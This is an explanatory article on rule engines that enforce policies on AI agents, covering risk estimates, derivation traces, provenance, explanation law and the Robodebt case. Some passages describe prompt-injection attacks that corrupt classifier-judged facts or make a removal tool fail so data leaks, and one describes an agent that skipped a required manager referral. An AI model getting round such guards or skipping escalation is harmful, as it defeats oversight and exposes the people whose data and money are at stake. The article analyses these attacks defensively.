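The researchers applied the method to 197 recorded sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs to check whether sensitive data might leave the system. They generated the initial probabilities at random and excluded runs with more than 12 initial facts and rules, because they needed the exact worst case to check the results against. The table shows the results for the shell commands with a limit of 50%. Praline is an earlier engine that also allows for correlated facts.

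| Method | Share of required blocks made | Share of blocks that were required |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% |
| Assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| Rounding each fact to yes or no | 70.2% | 100% |

A block counts as required here if the exact worst-case risk exceeds the limit, even if nothing would have leaked, so the new method's mathematics guarantees its perfect score in the first column. The second column is the better test, because estimates that are too high would cause unnecessary blocks, and there were very few. The new method took 0.22 seconds per calculation on average, compared with 1.0 for Praline. On the agent runs, it took 0.30 seconds, compared with 7.2 for Praline. It was slower than Praline on a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.33.

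Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, independence gives a 36% chance that at least one is, but the true chance is 20% if the files are copies of each other. The new method can use information about how files are correlated. When the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated and set the limit at 20%, 98% of the new method's blocks were required, compared with only 61% of those made under independence.

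Long runs are harder to handle because the risk adds up. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that the merged data is sensitive could be as high as 50 × 2% = 100%, so the engine has to block the transfer or ask a person. The researchers call this unavoidable unless someone knows how the facts are correlated. Someone also has to describe what each command does to the data. The researchers did this by hand for simple shell commands, but an agent that writes its own scripts keeps creating programs that nobody has described.

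### Attackers choose the cases

All of these percentages are averages over some collection of cases. A classifier that is right 98% of the time on ordinary messages may be wrong every time on a message written to deceive it. The 10% limit for five facts then fails too, because it holds for any correlation between the errors but only if each fact's error rate is 2%. If a ban has five judged conditions, the attacker needs to corrupt only one of them.

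In the file example, planted instructions might get the agent to rewrite file A in a code that the removal tool doesn't recognise. The tool then fails with a probability of 1 instead of 0.1. The worst-case risk rises from 30% to min(1, 0.9 + 0.2) = 100%, but an engine that still uses the old failure rate will report 30%.

The probabilistic verification paper assumes that attackers can't influence how often a tool fails. It suggests that this may hold if the inputs come only from trusted sources or the classifier has been trained to resist manipulation, and leaves others to check whether it does. An agent that reads email from strangers doesn't meet the first condition. The second is hard to establish, since a classifier trained against known tricks may still fail on new ones.

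As a precaution, Yang and colleagues give the models in QuadSentinel fixed prompts, pass them outside text only as values in a fixed format, and don't let them use tools. They still acknowledge that a skilled attacker might trick the state tracker into missing a violation. Chen and colleagues attacked the web agent rather than ShieldAgent, so their accuracy figures don't show how the guard would handle text written to mislead it.

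A company can reduce the danger by limiting how its rules use facts that a model has judged. If a customer's message is the only evidence that a manager approved a refund, the system should check for a signed record of the approval rather than have a model judge whether it is real. If a judged fact can only add a restriction, an attacker who corrupts it can do no more than the other rules already allow.

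### Two labels for ShieldAgent

Researchers disagree about how to classify such systems. Palumbo and colleagues list ShieldAgent under "deterministic enforcement", which they define as guarantees that adversarial inputs can't bypass. The probabilistic verification paper also groups it with deterministic systems. But Hong and colleagues count it among neural guardrails, because language models retrieve the rules and carry out the checks, so nobody can formally prove how it will behave.

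Hong and colleagues' label fits better. Palumbo and colleagues note that some of ShieldAgent's facts come from language models. A web page that misleads one of those models can change the verdict, so ShieldAgent shouldn't meet Palumbo and colleagues' own definition. Its final calculation gives the same answer for the same facts and weights, which may be why others call it deterministic.

The same test applies to each FORGE rule separately. The limit of 1,000 unscanned lines of code depends on a count, which the wording of a web page cannot change. If a FORGE policy relies on a classifier to decide whether a message is private, it is as open to deception as ShieldAgent's rules, even though the same Datalog engine applies both FORGE rules.

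## How an inference becomes a step-by-step trace

A reviewer needs a record of how the engine reached its decision to tell whether it blocked an action because of a count or a classifier's output. Forward inference doesn't create this record automatically. When it finishes, the store contains "payment-1 is large" and "payment-1 is forbidden" but nothing that connects them. To produce a trace, the engine also has to save how it derived each fact when it adds it.

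The simplest thing to save is the rule and the premises that met its conditions. For the invented payment of 60,000 dollars without treasury approval, that makes two entries:

| New fact | Rule | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| isA(payment-1, large payment) | Large size | amount(payment-1, 60,000) and 60,000 ≥ 50,000 |
| forbidden(payment-1) | Large-payment ban | isA(payment-1, large payment) |

A program then reads the entries backwards. It starts with the conclusion, looks up its premises, looks up the premises of those, and stops at facts that came from outside the engine. The result is a derivation tree, which researchers usually call a proof tree:

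- payment-1 is forbidden (large-payment ban)
  - payment-1 is a large payment (large size)
    - the amount of payment-1 is 60,000 dollars (from the tool call)
    - 60,000 is at least 50,000 (arithmetic)

Anyone who has the rules can check this tree line by line without running the engine. If the agent's software misread the amount, the wrong number will appear in the tree.

In AgenticRei's payments policy, the extraction step compares the amount with the limit, so the lowest line of the tree would be "payment-1 is a high-value transaction", without either figure. The engine could make the comparison instead. *Reasoning*, a chapter of Oxford Semantic Technologies' RDFox manual, includes a rule that puts anyone with a salary above 50,000 pounds in a higher tax band. A payment limit could be written the same way, and the comparison would then appear in the tree.

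### Rebuilding the tree on request

An engine that derives millions of facts would need a lot of memory to save every premise. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) describes a method that uses less memory for Soufflé, a Datalog engine often used to find faults in large computer programs. Soufflé stores a small annotation with each derived fact and reconstructs a fact's proof tree only when someone asks for it. In tests that derived tens of millions of facts about Java programs, Soufflé took on average 1.27 times as long and used 1.45 times as much memory with the annotations as without them.

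Soufflé reconstructs the tree with the fewest levels. Facts from outside the engine have height 0, and a derived fact is one level above its highest premise. The height of a fact's shortest tree therefore equals the number of the round in which forward inference first adds the fact. Forward inference marked payment-1 as large in the first round and forbidden in the second, so the tree above has height 2. To rebuild its top level, a program only has to find a rule that yields "forbidden" from facts that were in the store after the first round.

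The engine has to choose one derivation tree because a fact can have infinitely many. Suppose a hospital merges two ontologies, one that makes "health record" a kind of "medical record" and one that does the reverse. A file is then a health record because it is a medical record, and a medical record because it is a health record, and a tree can repeat these two steps any number of times. Forward inference still ends, since each fact is stored only once, but there is no limit on how deep a tree can be.

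In the program analyses that Zhao and colleagues studied, even the shortest tree can have more than 200 levels. Their tool therefore displays a few levels at a time, and the user follows whichever branch looks wrong. Policies for payments or refunds will rarely produce trees deep enough to need this.

### Two reasons for one block

The shortest tree can also mislead. Suppose the company adds a second ban:

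payee(P, S) ∧ onSanctionsList(S) → forbidden(P)

Payment-1 goes to supplier-7, which is on the sanctions list, so two bans now forbid it. The sanctions ban takes one step to derive and the large-payment ban takes two, so the shortest tree shows only the sanctions ban. An employee who gets supplier-7 taken off the list will find the payment still blocked because of its size.

A provenance polynomial records both reasons in one expression. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen extended this notation to Datalog in 2007, according to *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022). Each outside fact gets a letter. Here a is the amount of the payment, b is its payee and c is the entry on the sanctions list. Multiplication joins facts that a derivation uses together, and addition separates alternative derivations:

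forbidden(payment-1) = a + b · c

*Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) gives the general definition. For a fact f, the polynomial is

p(f) = Σ_τ Π_ℓ x_ℓ

where τ runs over the trees for f, ℓ over the leaves of each tree, and x_ℓ is the letter for the fact at that leaf.

A correction can be tested by setting the false fact to 0 and the rest to 1. Removing supplier-7 from the list makes c zero, but a is still 1, so the block remains. If the amount was also mistyped and should have been 6,000, both terms are zero and neither ban applies. With every letter set to 1, the polynomial equals the number of derivations, which is two here. *PUG* (2018) has an example with the polynomial p³ + 2pqr, which represents three derivations. One uses the fact p three times, and the other two each use p, q and r once.

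The merged-file example in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* has the same structure as the payment, since either one fact alone or two together make the file sensitive. The paper stores such derivations as a graph with separate nodes for facts and rules, and attaches probabilities to the graph. An engine can therefore use the same record to explain why it blocked an action and to calculate a risk.

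Some systems store only a fact's "lineage", the list of everything that contributed to it. Lineage doesn't show which items were needed together ("and") and which were alternatives ("or"). *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) gives the example x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, which lineage reduces to x₁x₂x₃. For payment-1, the lineage would be a, b and c, so the employee couldn't use it to tell that a new sanctions list won't release the payment.

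With recursive rules, the sum may have infinitely many terms. It becomes finite if one ignores any derivation that uses all the facts of another plus some more, so that a + a · b counts as a. The shortened sum is enough to find out which facts a verdict depends on.

### How many explanations there can be

Someone who contests a block mostly needs the minimal sets of facts that are enough to cause it, meaning sets that would no longer be enough if any fact were removed. For payment-1, these sets are {a} and {b, c}. To lift the bans, the employee has to refute at least one fact in each set.

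Database researchers use a slightly broader notion, "why-provenance", which collects the set of leaves of every tree. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a database of five facts about which points can be reached from a starting point, a. Two of the facts are enough to show that point d can be reached. A longer derivation uses all five by reaching b and c from a, then a again from b and c, and finally d. The conclusion has infinitely many trees but only these two sets of leaves, and the second set is plainly a poor explanation. The paper proposes allowing only "unambiguous" trees, in which a fact must have the same derivation wherever it occurs. This excludes the detour, which derives a in two different ways.

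Calautti and colleagues also showed that checking whether a given set of facts is one of these explanations is easy without recursion but NP-complete with recursive rules. With recursive rules, every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case as the database grows, although reaching the verdict takes only polynomial time. The payments rules aren't recursive, but the rule that chains "is a kind of" links is, so any policy that relies on an ontology may be slow to check in this way.

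The number of explanations can also grow exponentially with the number of stages in an inference. Suppose an ontology connects "leukaemia record" to "protected health information" in ten stages, with a choice of two intermediate classes at each stage. The ontology needs only 40 links, but they form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different routes, each a minimal set of links that justifies the ban. A graph in which the routes share their nodes stays small, so a log can store that graph, and a program can extract explanations from it later.

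Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, published in October, report that the best current method uses a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for logical puzzles, to list explanations one at a time. They doubt that people want thousands of explanations that hardly differ. Their alternative is to choose k explanations D₁ to Dₖ that differ as much as possible, by maximising

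Σ_{i<j} d(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

where d counts the facts that appear in one of the two sets but not in both. The distance between {a} and {b, c}, for example, is 3.

Finding the most diverse set of explanations is NP-hard, even for a policy with a single rule. In experiments, exact methods were practical for up to three explanations. A faster method guarantees at least half the maximum diversity and usually came close to it, mostly in well under a second. That is fast enough for an employee who asks why a payment failed, but slow compared with AgenticRei's check, so an enforcement point would do better to give one reason immediately and leave the others for later.

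### Blocks that rest on something missing

The tree for payment-1 accounts for the ban but not for the whole verdict, because treasury approval would have overridden the ban. The trace also has to show that the exception failed. When a payment arrives without an amount, the engine can't derive a ban at all and returns DEFAULT-DENY. There is no tree to print, only a list of permissions that didn't apply:

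- payment-2 is permitted: not derived
  - the ordinary permission failed, because payment-2 is not known to be an ordinary payment
    - no amount for payment-2
  - the treasury exception failed for two reasons
    - payment-2 is not known to be a large payment, because it has no amount
    - no treasury approval for payment-2

*Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (2020) defines a why-not explanation as one that connects a missing fact to every failed derivation that could have produced it. The list of failures can be long. If any of 500 managers could have approved a payment but none did, there are 500 failed derivations, each missing a different approval. A person wants to read "no manager approved this payment", so a program has to group the failures.

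Soufflé's annotations can't explain why a fact is missing, because a fact that doesn't exist has no annotation. Zhao and colleagues instead let the user guide the search through a failed proof tree. Provenance polynomials have a similar gap, since each letter in them stands for a fact that is present. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) calls negation a "stumbling block" for the method and extends it to logics with negation.

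An absence is also harder to verify than a derivation. An auditor needs only two rules and one amount to confirm that payment-1 was forbidden, but needs every rule and fact the engine had to confirm that nothing permitted payment-2. In AgenticRei, DEFAULT-DENY can also result from a timeout or a software error, in which case the engine may not have finished its search for a permission. The log should distinguish such failures from a missing amount, because they require repairing the engine rather than supplying the amount.

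A verdict that depends on priority needs a further entry in its trace. If the treasury approves the payment of 60,000 dollars, the trace should show the permission, the ban it overrode, and the priority rule that decided between them. Without the ban, the trace would look much like that of an ordinary payment. According to its documentation, Spindle, a reasoning program for rules that can defeat one another, produces explanation trees that include the defeated rules and how the conflict was resolved.

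### What it takes to replay a decision

A trace could be wrong because of a bug in the engine, or because someone edited it. The strongest check is to run the decision again. Joshi and colleagues describe why companies may need to. In a typical company, the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, so when someone challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it. For a replay, the log needs at least the following:

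| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Facts with their values | An amount of 49,000 leads to a different verdict from 60,000 |
| Version of the rules and ontology | The company may have changed the limit or moved a class since |
| Version and settings of the engine | A new version may draw different conclusions from the same files |
| Time of the decision | Credentials expire, and daily totals return to zero |

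The facts in a trace have to include any stored data the engine looked up, such as the total already paid to a supplier that day, and the answers of any model that judged a fact. If a replay runs the model again, the answer may differ, and the company couldn't tell whether the rules or the model had changed the verdict.

A verdict can depend on the engine's version. RDFox translates OWL ontologies into its own rules as far as it can. Oxford Semantic Technologies gives the example of an ontology in which every person is either a child or an adult. RDFox's rules can't express "either … or", so RDFox loads the statement, issues a warning and reasons without it. If a later version translated more of the ontology, the same file could produce a different verdict.

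For each decision, AgenticRei, by Joshi and colleagues, logs part of the information needed for a replay: the rule that matched, how long the check took, who issued the credentials, and a hash of the policy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The hash therefore identifies the policy version in force, but nobody can reconstruct the policy from it, so the company has to keep a copy of every version.

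The log contains the names of attributes but not their values. For payment-1, an auditor could learn that the large-payment ban matched and which version of the policy contained it, but not that the amount was 60,000 dollars. The paper doesn't explain this choice, but a likely reason is that a log full of account numbers or diagnoses would attract thieves. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that to reproduce a decision fully, they would also have to log the "staged request graph", the triples that the extraction step built from the tool call. They add that their log is append-only but not tamper-evident. The software never rewrites an entry, but if an administrator altered the file, nothing in it would reveal the change.

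The AgenticRei paper also says that the record can serve as machine-verifiable evidence for an auditor. The record is evidence of which policy was in force, but not of whether the engine applied it correctly. The missing pieces look easy to add. A company could keep the values in a separate, encrypted log. RDFox can also explain its conclusions, and an older manual from Oxford Semantic Technologies has a section on this titled "Explaining How Facts are Derived". However, the AgenticRei paper describes logging only the matched rule.

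A duty such as reporting a large payment comes after the verdict, so the log of the decision can't show whether anyone fulfilled it. Joshi and colleagues plan to store a receipt signed by the report's recipient next to the duty. One query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt.

### Laws that change

The rules in a policy graph come from laws that legislators amend, so an auditor may also have to find out which version of a law was in force on the day of a decision. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) addresses this with an interface to the SAT-Graph, a graph of legal texts, and takes its examples from the Brazilian constitution. The graph stores each provision separately from its versions, and each version has a period of validity and a link to the amendment that produced it.

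A language model chooses from a fixed set of operations rather than writing its own database queries, because a query that omits the date could return an outdated provision without raising an error. Suppose a user asks what the opening of Article 6 said on May 20, 2001. The model first turns the question into a plan. The interface then searches for the provision the user means and returns a ranked list of candidates with scores. After the model picks a candidate, one operation fetches the version valid on that date, and another fetches its text. Finally, the model writes the answer.

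Three of these stages involve a model or an approximate search: planning, finding the provision and writing the answer. The operations between finding the provision and writing the answer are deterministic, so they return the same result whenever the graph, the provision and the dates are the same. De Martim calls this separation "Probability Isolation". The software logs every operation with its inputs and outputs, so a reader can compare each claim in the answer with what the graph returned. For now a person would have to do this, as de Martim suggests automating the comparison in future work.

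The log can also show where a provision came from. In another example, a user asks how Article 6 changed when it gained a right to housing. The plan retrieves all versions of the article, finds the first that contains the Portuguese word for housing, and follows its link to Constitutional Amendment No. 26 of 2000. A comparison with the previous version shows that the amendment only added the words "a moradia".

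The interface's most useful feature for a replay is that it takes two dates, the date for which a provision's validity is checked and the date from which someone looks back at it. Suppose an agent sends data abroad on March 10 under a provision that a court annuls in June, with effect from January. The provision was valid on March 10 as seen from that day, but not as seen from today. A company needs the view from March 10 to check whether its agent followed the law as known at the time, and the view from today to find out which transfers to put right.

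The interface finds legal text but doesn't decide whether an action complies, which de Martim leaves to the model and to human professionals. A company would still have to connect each rule in its engine to the version of the provision it came from. The design also depends on a complete graph. If somebody forgot to enter an amendment, the operations would return the old text. The interface catches only some mistaken plans. It rejects an invalid date or an operation that doesn't exist, but it runs a well-formed plan that consults the wrong law. De Martim reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often models would choose the right operations.

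### Where the trace stops

Every derivation tree ends in facts that the engine accepted without proof. Under the airline's rule on compensation, the lowest line might read "the customer did not ask for compensation (judged by a model)". The tree shows how that judgment led to the block, but not why the model made it. The log can include the conversation, the question put to the model and the model's version, so that a person can judge again whether the customer asked, but the engine can't derive the answer from them.

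The trace doesn't include the agent's reasons either. The tree for payment-1 would be identical whether the agent was paying a genuine invoice, had misread one, or was following instructions that a fraudster had planted in an email. Someone investigating the fraud would need a record of what the agent had read, such as FORGE's event graph. That record can show that the email came before the payment and could have influenced it, but not that it did.

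Some products fill this gap by having a language model write down its reasons and saving them in a graph. *Architecting Graph-Based Agentic System* describes one called LoanGuard AI, which checks loans against the standards of Australia's banking regulator. Pastor, who built it, works for Neo4j, a company that sells graph databases. One layer of the graph holds borrowers and loans, and a second holds the standards, divided into sections and thresholds. The system retrieves the sections relevant to a loan and passes them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which decides whether the loan complies. It then writes each step into a third layer, with the section cited, the threshold, the borrower's value and a conclusion. One assessment produced 22 nodes and 32 links.

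A reviewer can follow the network's links from the verdict to the threshold and then to the section of the standard, much as in a derivation. Pastor argues that anyone can therefore reconstruct a decision "from first principles". But in LoanGuard AI, the link between premises and conclusion exists because the model wrote it, and the database would store that link even if the conclusion didn't follow. An engine producing a derivation adds a conclusion because a rule yields it from the premises, and another program can repeat the step. Pastor set the model's temperature to zero to make its answers more consistent, but this doesn't correct wrong inferences.

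In the supermarket test by Bandara and colleagues, an agent noted that an order conflicted with a rule but didn't refer it to a manager. If a graph had stored that reasoning step by step, each step would have had a correct citation, but the decision would still have been wrong. A rationale can also be a sound argument without being what led the model to its verdict, and a reader can't tell from the stored text whether it was.

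LoanGuard AI's record is still better than a verdict alone. It separates retrieval from judgment, so when a verdict is wrong, a reviewer can check whether the graph supplied the wrong section or the model misread the right one. It also puts the thresholds and the borrower's values where ordinary software can read them. If a step claims that a loan exceeds the permitted share of a property's value, a short program can compare the two numbers and reject the step if the claim is false. That part of the rationale would then be as easy to check as the line "60,000 is at least 50,000". A person, or a rule that someone has written, would still have to determine whether the model picked the threshold that applies to this borrower.

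## Whether a trace of rules explains a decision

The derivation for payment-1 stops at the rule that forbids large payments and doesn't include the company's reason for the rule. Researchers ran into this problem with MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that helped doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and asked the doctor for facts it needed. At any question the doctor could type "WHY". *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In answer to WHY, it shows the rule it is trying to apply and separates the conditions already established, such as the bacterium's shape, from the one still open. A second WHY shows the goal that the rule serves. The doctor could also type "HOW" to see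 the evidence, which was either another rule or the doctor's own earlier answer, and could use the two commands to explore the whole chain of inference. Scott and colleagues thought that printing the rules in English could serve as an explanation if the rules adequately showed why the program had acted.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

That assumption failed when Clancey tried to teach medical students with the same rules. His standard example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules mentioned neither fact. The program could report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was six, but it could not explain to a student why age mattered.

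Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The rule's writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, and they added the age condition so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about them. A trace shows both conditions side by side, so a student could easily conclude that the disease behaves differently after 17. The numbers attached to the rules were also ambiguous, because they combined how likely a diagnosis was with how dangerous it would be to overlook.

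Clancey points out that someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If a child has an infection that might be fatal and only tetracycline will cure it, the drug is worth giving even if it blackens the child's teeth. A company probably doesn't want its agent to reason like this about payment limits. But when the engine blocks a payment, an employee deciding whether to grant an exception needs to know what the limit is for.

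The reasons for a rule are hard to recover later. Doctors who believed and followed a rule very often couldn't explain why it was correct, and when Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their conditions were for. A compliance department trying to learn why a ten-year-old limit exists may find that the people who set it have left.

### Storing the reasons

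In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to prevent the reasons from being lost. He worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. The old version could translate its trace into English, but many of the steps were bookkeeping. After finding that a patient had an underactive thyroid, it reported moving the condition from one list to another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Nothing in the output made it plain that the program was going to lower the dose, or why. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

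In XPLAIN, a second program writes the advisor. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and draws on two stores of knowledge. One holds facts about causes, such as that low potassium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm. The other holds general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes it more dangerous. The program combines the two into specific instructions, including one to check potassium and reduce the dose if the level is low, and records how it derived them. When a doctor asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses that record to answer that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous rhythm.

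A policy graph could store reasons as triples. For the invented payments policy, they might look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| large-payment ban | implements | treasury manual, section 4 |
| large-payment ban | has purpose | limiting losses from fraud |
| 50,000-dollar limit | set by | finance committee |
| large-payment ban | assumes | nobody splits a payment |

The first triple lets a reader compare the rule with the text it came from, if the link leads to the version in force at the time. The last triple would help an employee who notices six payments of 9,000 dollars to the same supplier. The trace of each payment has no errors, but the ban's assumption no longer holds.

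These triples would be less reliable than XPLAIN's record. Swartout objected to explanations that programmers write by hand and attach to code, because somebody can change the code without updating the explanation. A triple that records a purpose has the same weakness. XPLAIN avoids it by deriving the instructions from the reasons, but a company can't derive a limit of 50,000 dollars from the aim of preventing fraud, which would justify 40,000 just as well. Ten years after his study of MYCIN, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer thought that a recorded reason shows a rule to be correct. He valued such records because they help later readers interpret and improve the rule.

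### What readers ask

How much a trace explains also depends on who reads it. In 1979 Swartout recorded medical students and more senior trainees using the old digitalis program and answered their questions himself. They asked three main kinds of question. Some wanted to know how the program had calculated a figure, which a trace can answer. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.) The rest didn't understand the program's questions. One was unsure whether to call a patient's kidney function "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing.

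XPLAIN handles the first two kinds but not the third. AgenticRei's traces could cause the same confusion, since a reader who sees "high-value transaction" has to know what the company counts as high. The trial was informal and Swartout didn't analyse it statistically, so it is evidence of what people ask about a program's reasoning but not of how often they would misread a proof. Wallis and Shortliffe made a similar criticism of MYCIN, which gave everyone the same explanation whatever they knew or wanted to find out.

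Clancey also noticed that an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. Asking readers whether an explanation satisfied them is therefore a poor test of whether it is true.

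### What European law asks for

The GDPR gives people rights when software makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. These rules would normally cover an agent that refuses someone a loan, but usually not one that pays a company's suppliers. Article 15 gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

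The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same method, so she could check the result.

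In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand the reasons for the decision and contest it. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step was enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

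A company that sends customers its raw derivations could therefore still break the law, especially if the derivations run to dozens of lines. But a derivation is a good source for the explanation the court described. It lists the personal data the engine used and the rules it actually applied, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

An engine can also reliably work out what would have changed the result, because the company can rerun the rules with different data. As with the payment that two bans forbade, the explanation has to cover every reason for the refusal. If a phone company refuses a customer because of both a low income and an unpaid bill but mentions only the bill, the customer might pay it, apply again and be refused again.

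The Austrian case also shows how a complete and correct trace could be almost useless to the person affected. If the phone company had used a rule engine, the whole derivation might have been that the customer's score was 430 and the minimum was 500. She would still have needed to know how the credit agency had arrived at the score. A trace has the same limit whenever a verdict depends mainly on a fact judged by a model.

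Companies can't avoid explaining a decision just by calling their rules a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that systems classed as "high-risk" can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't require a record of reasons. A log of the rule engine's verdicts, with times and inputs, may meet much of Article 12's requirement, but it would leave out any action that bypassed the enforcement point.

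Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also covers decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output. A derivation can supply the main elements of the engine's result. But it doesn't record whether the employee examined the case or simply clicked "accept", which the company also needs to know to describe the system's role.

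Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 12. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that launches a lending agent in November 2027 might not have to comply for years.

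Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements and was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so in practice people probably can't rely on it before then.

### Robodebt

None of these duties ensures that the rules themselves are lawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

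The scheme compared tax office records with welfare agency records. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread the total evenly across the two-week periods.

Take an invented case with simplified benefit rules. Mia earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year. Then she loses her job and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200. Since she has no income while on the benefit, she owes nothing. Averaging divides her annual income of 26,000 dollars by 26, which gives 1,000 in every fortnight. The benefit would then fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 400 dollars, leaving 100. A rule engine could produce this trace:

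- Mia owes 5,200 dollars (13 fortnights × 400 dollars overpaid)
  - she received 500 dollars in each fortnight (welfare agency)
  - she was entitled to 100 dollars in each fortnight (benefit rule)
    - her income was 1,000 dollars in each fortnight (averaging rule)
      - her annual income was 26,000 dollars (tax office)

The debt is false because the averaging rule assigns Mia income in fortnights when she had none. But the arithmetic is right, both agencies' records are true, and each line of the trace follows from those below it. An auditor who replayed the decision would get 5,200 dollars every time.

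The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme delivered its final report in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it concluded that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that its method of calculating income broke the Social Security Act. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The report, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also named the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm.

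Mia would have benefited most from the trace. She knows she earned nothing while on the benefit, so she would spot the false line at once and could contest it instead of a bare total. Even after the inquiry, welfare recipients often didn't get this much information. Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still contained little about why or how a debt had arisen.

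A lawyer would have noticed the averaging rule in the trace and could have compared it with the Act. The trace would have added little for the officials in charge, since they had chosen averaging. Better records don't help much if the people who can stop a scheme don't want to. Victims, public servants and legal experts warned about the scheme repeatedly, but ministers dismissed or ignored them for almost five years, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That statement comes from political opponents of those ministers, but it is consistent with how long the scheme lasted.

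### A wrong rule that people can read

Those who favour rule engines can draw the opposite lesson from Robodebt. The scheme used one fixed method, so its critics could focus on that method. The Federal Court found averaging unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly that way. It could do this without arguing about each person's circumstances. If a language model had assessed each case without a fixed method, some debts would have been right and others wrong for many different reasons, and somebody would have had to review them all.

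A good trace makes such a correction even easier. If the agency stores every decision with the rules behind it, a single query can find all the debts that depended on averaging, and the agency can recalculate them with a corrected rule. This is the best argument for traces as a tool of accountability, and it applies equally to an agent that has wrongly refused thousands of refunds.

A fixed rule repeats its mistake in every case it covers. In Robodebt, more than four years passed before a court stopped the practice, and by then the error had affected hundreds of thousands of people. If their letters had shown the fortnightly figures, many of them could have spotted the mistake in the first months. A company that keeps its traces in an internal log for auditors loses this early warning, because the people most likely to recognise a false fact never see it.

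What counts as "readable" also depends on the reader. Clancey doubted that a doctor new to MYCIN could safely change its table of protein values without first learning why the table was correct. Mia needs no training to see that her income is recorded incorrectly. But if the facts are right and the rule is unlawful, she would have to compare the rule with the Social Security Act to find the error, and the trace doesn't contain the Act.

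## Turning regulations into rules without changing their meaning

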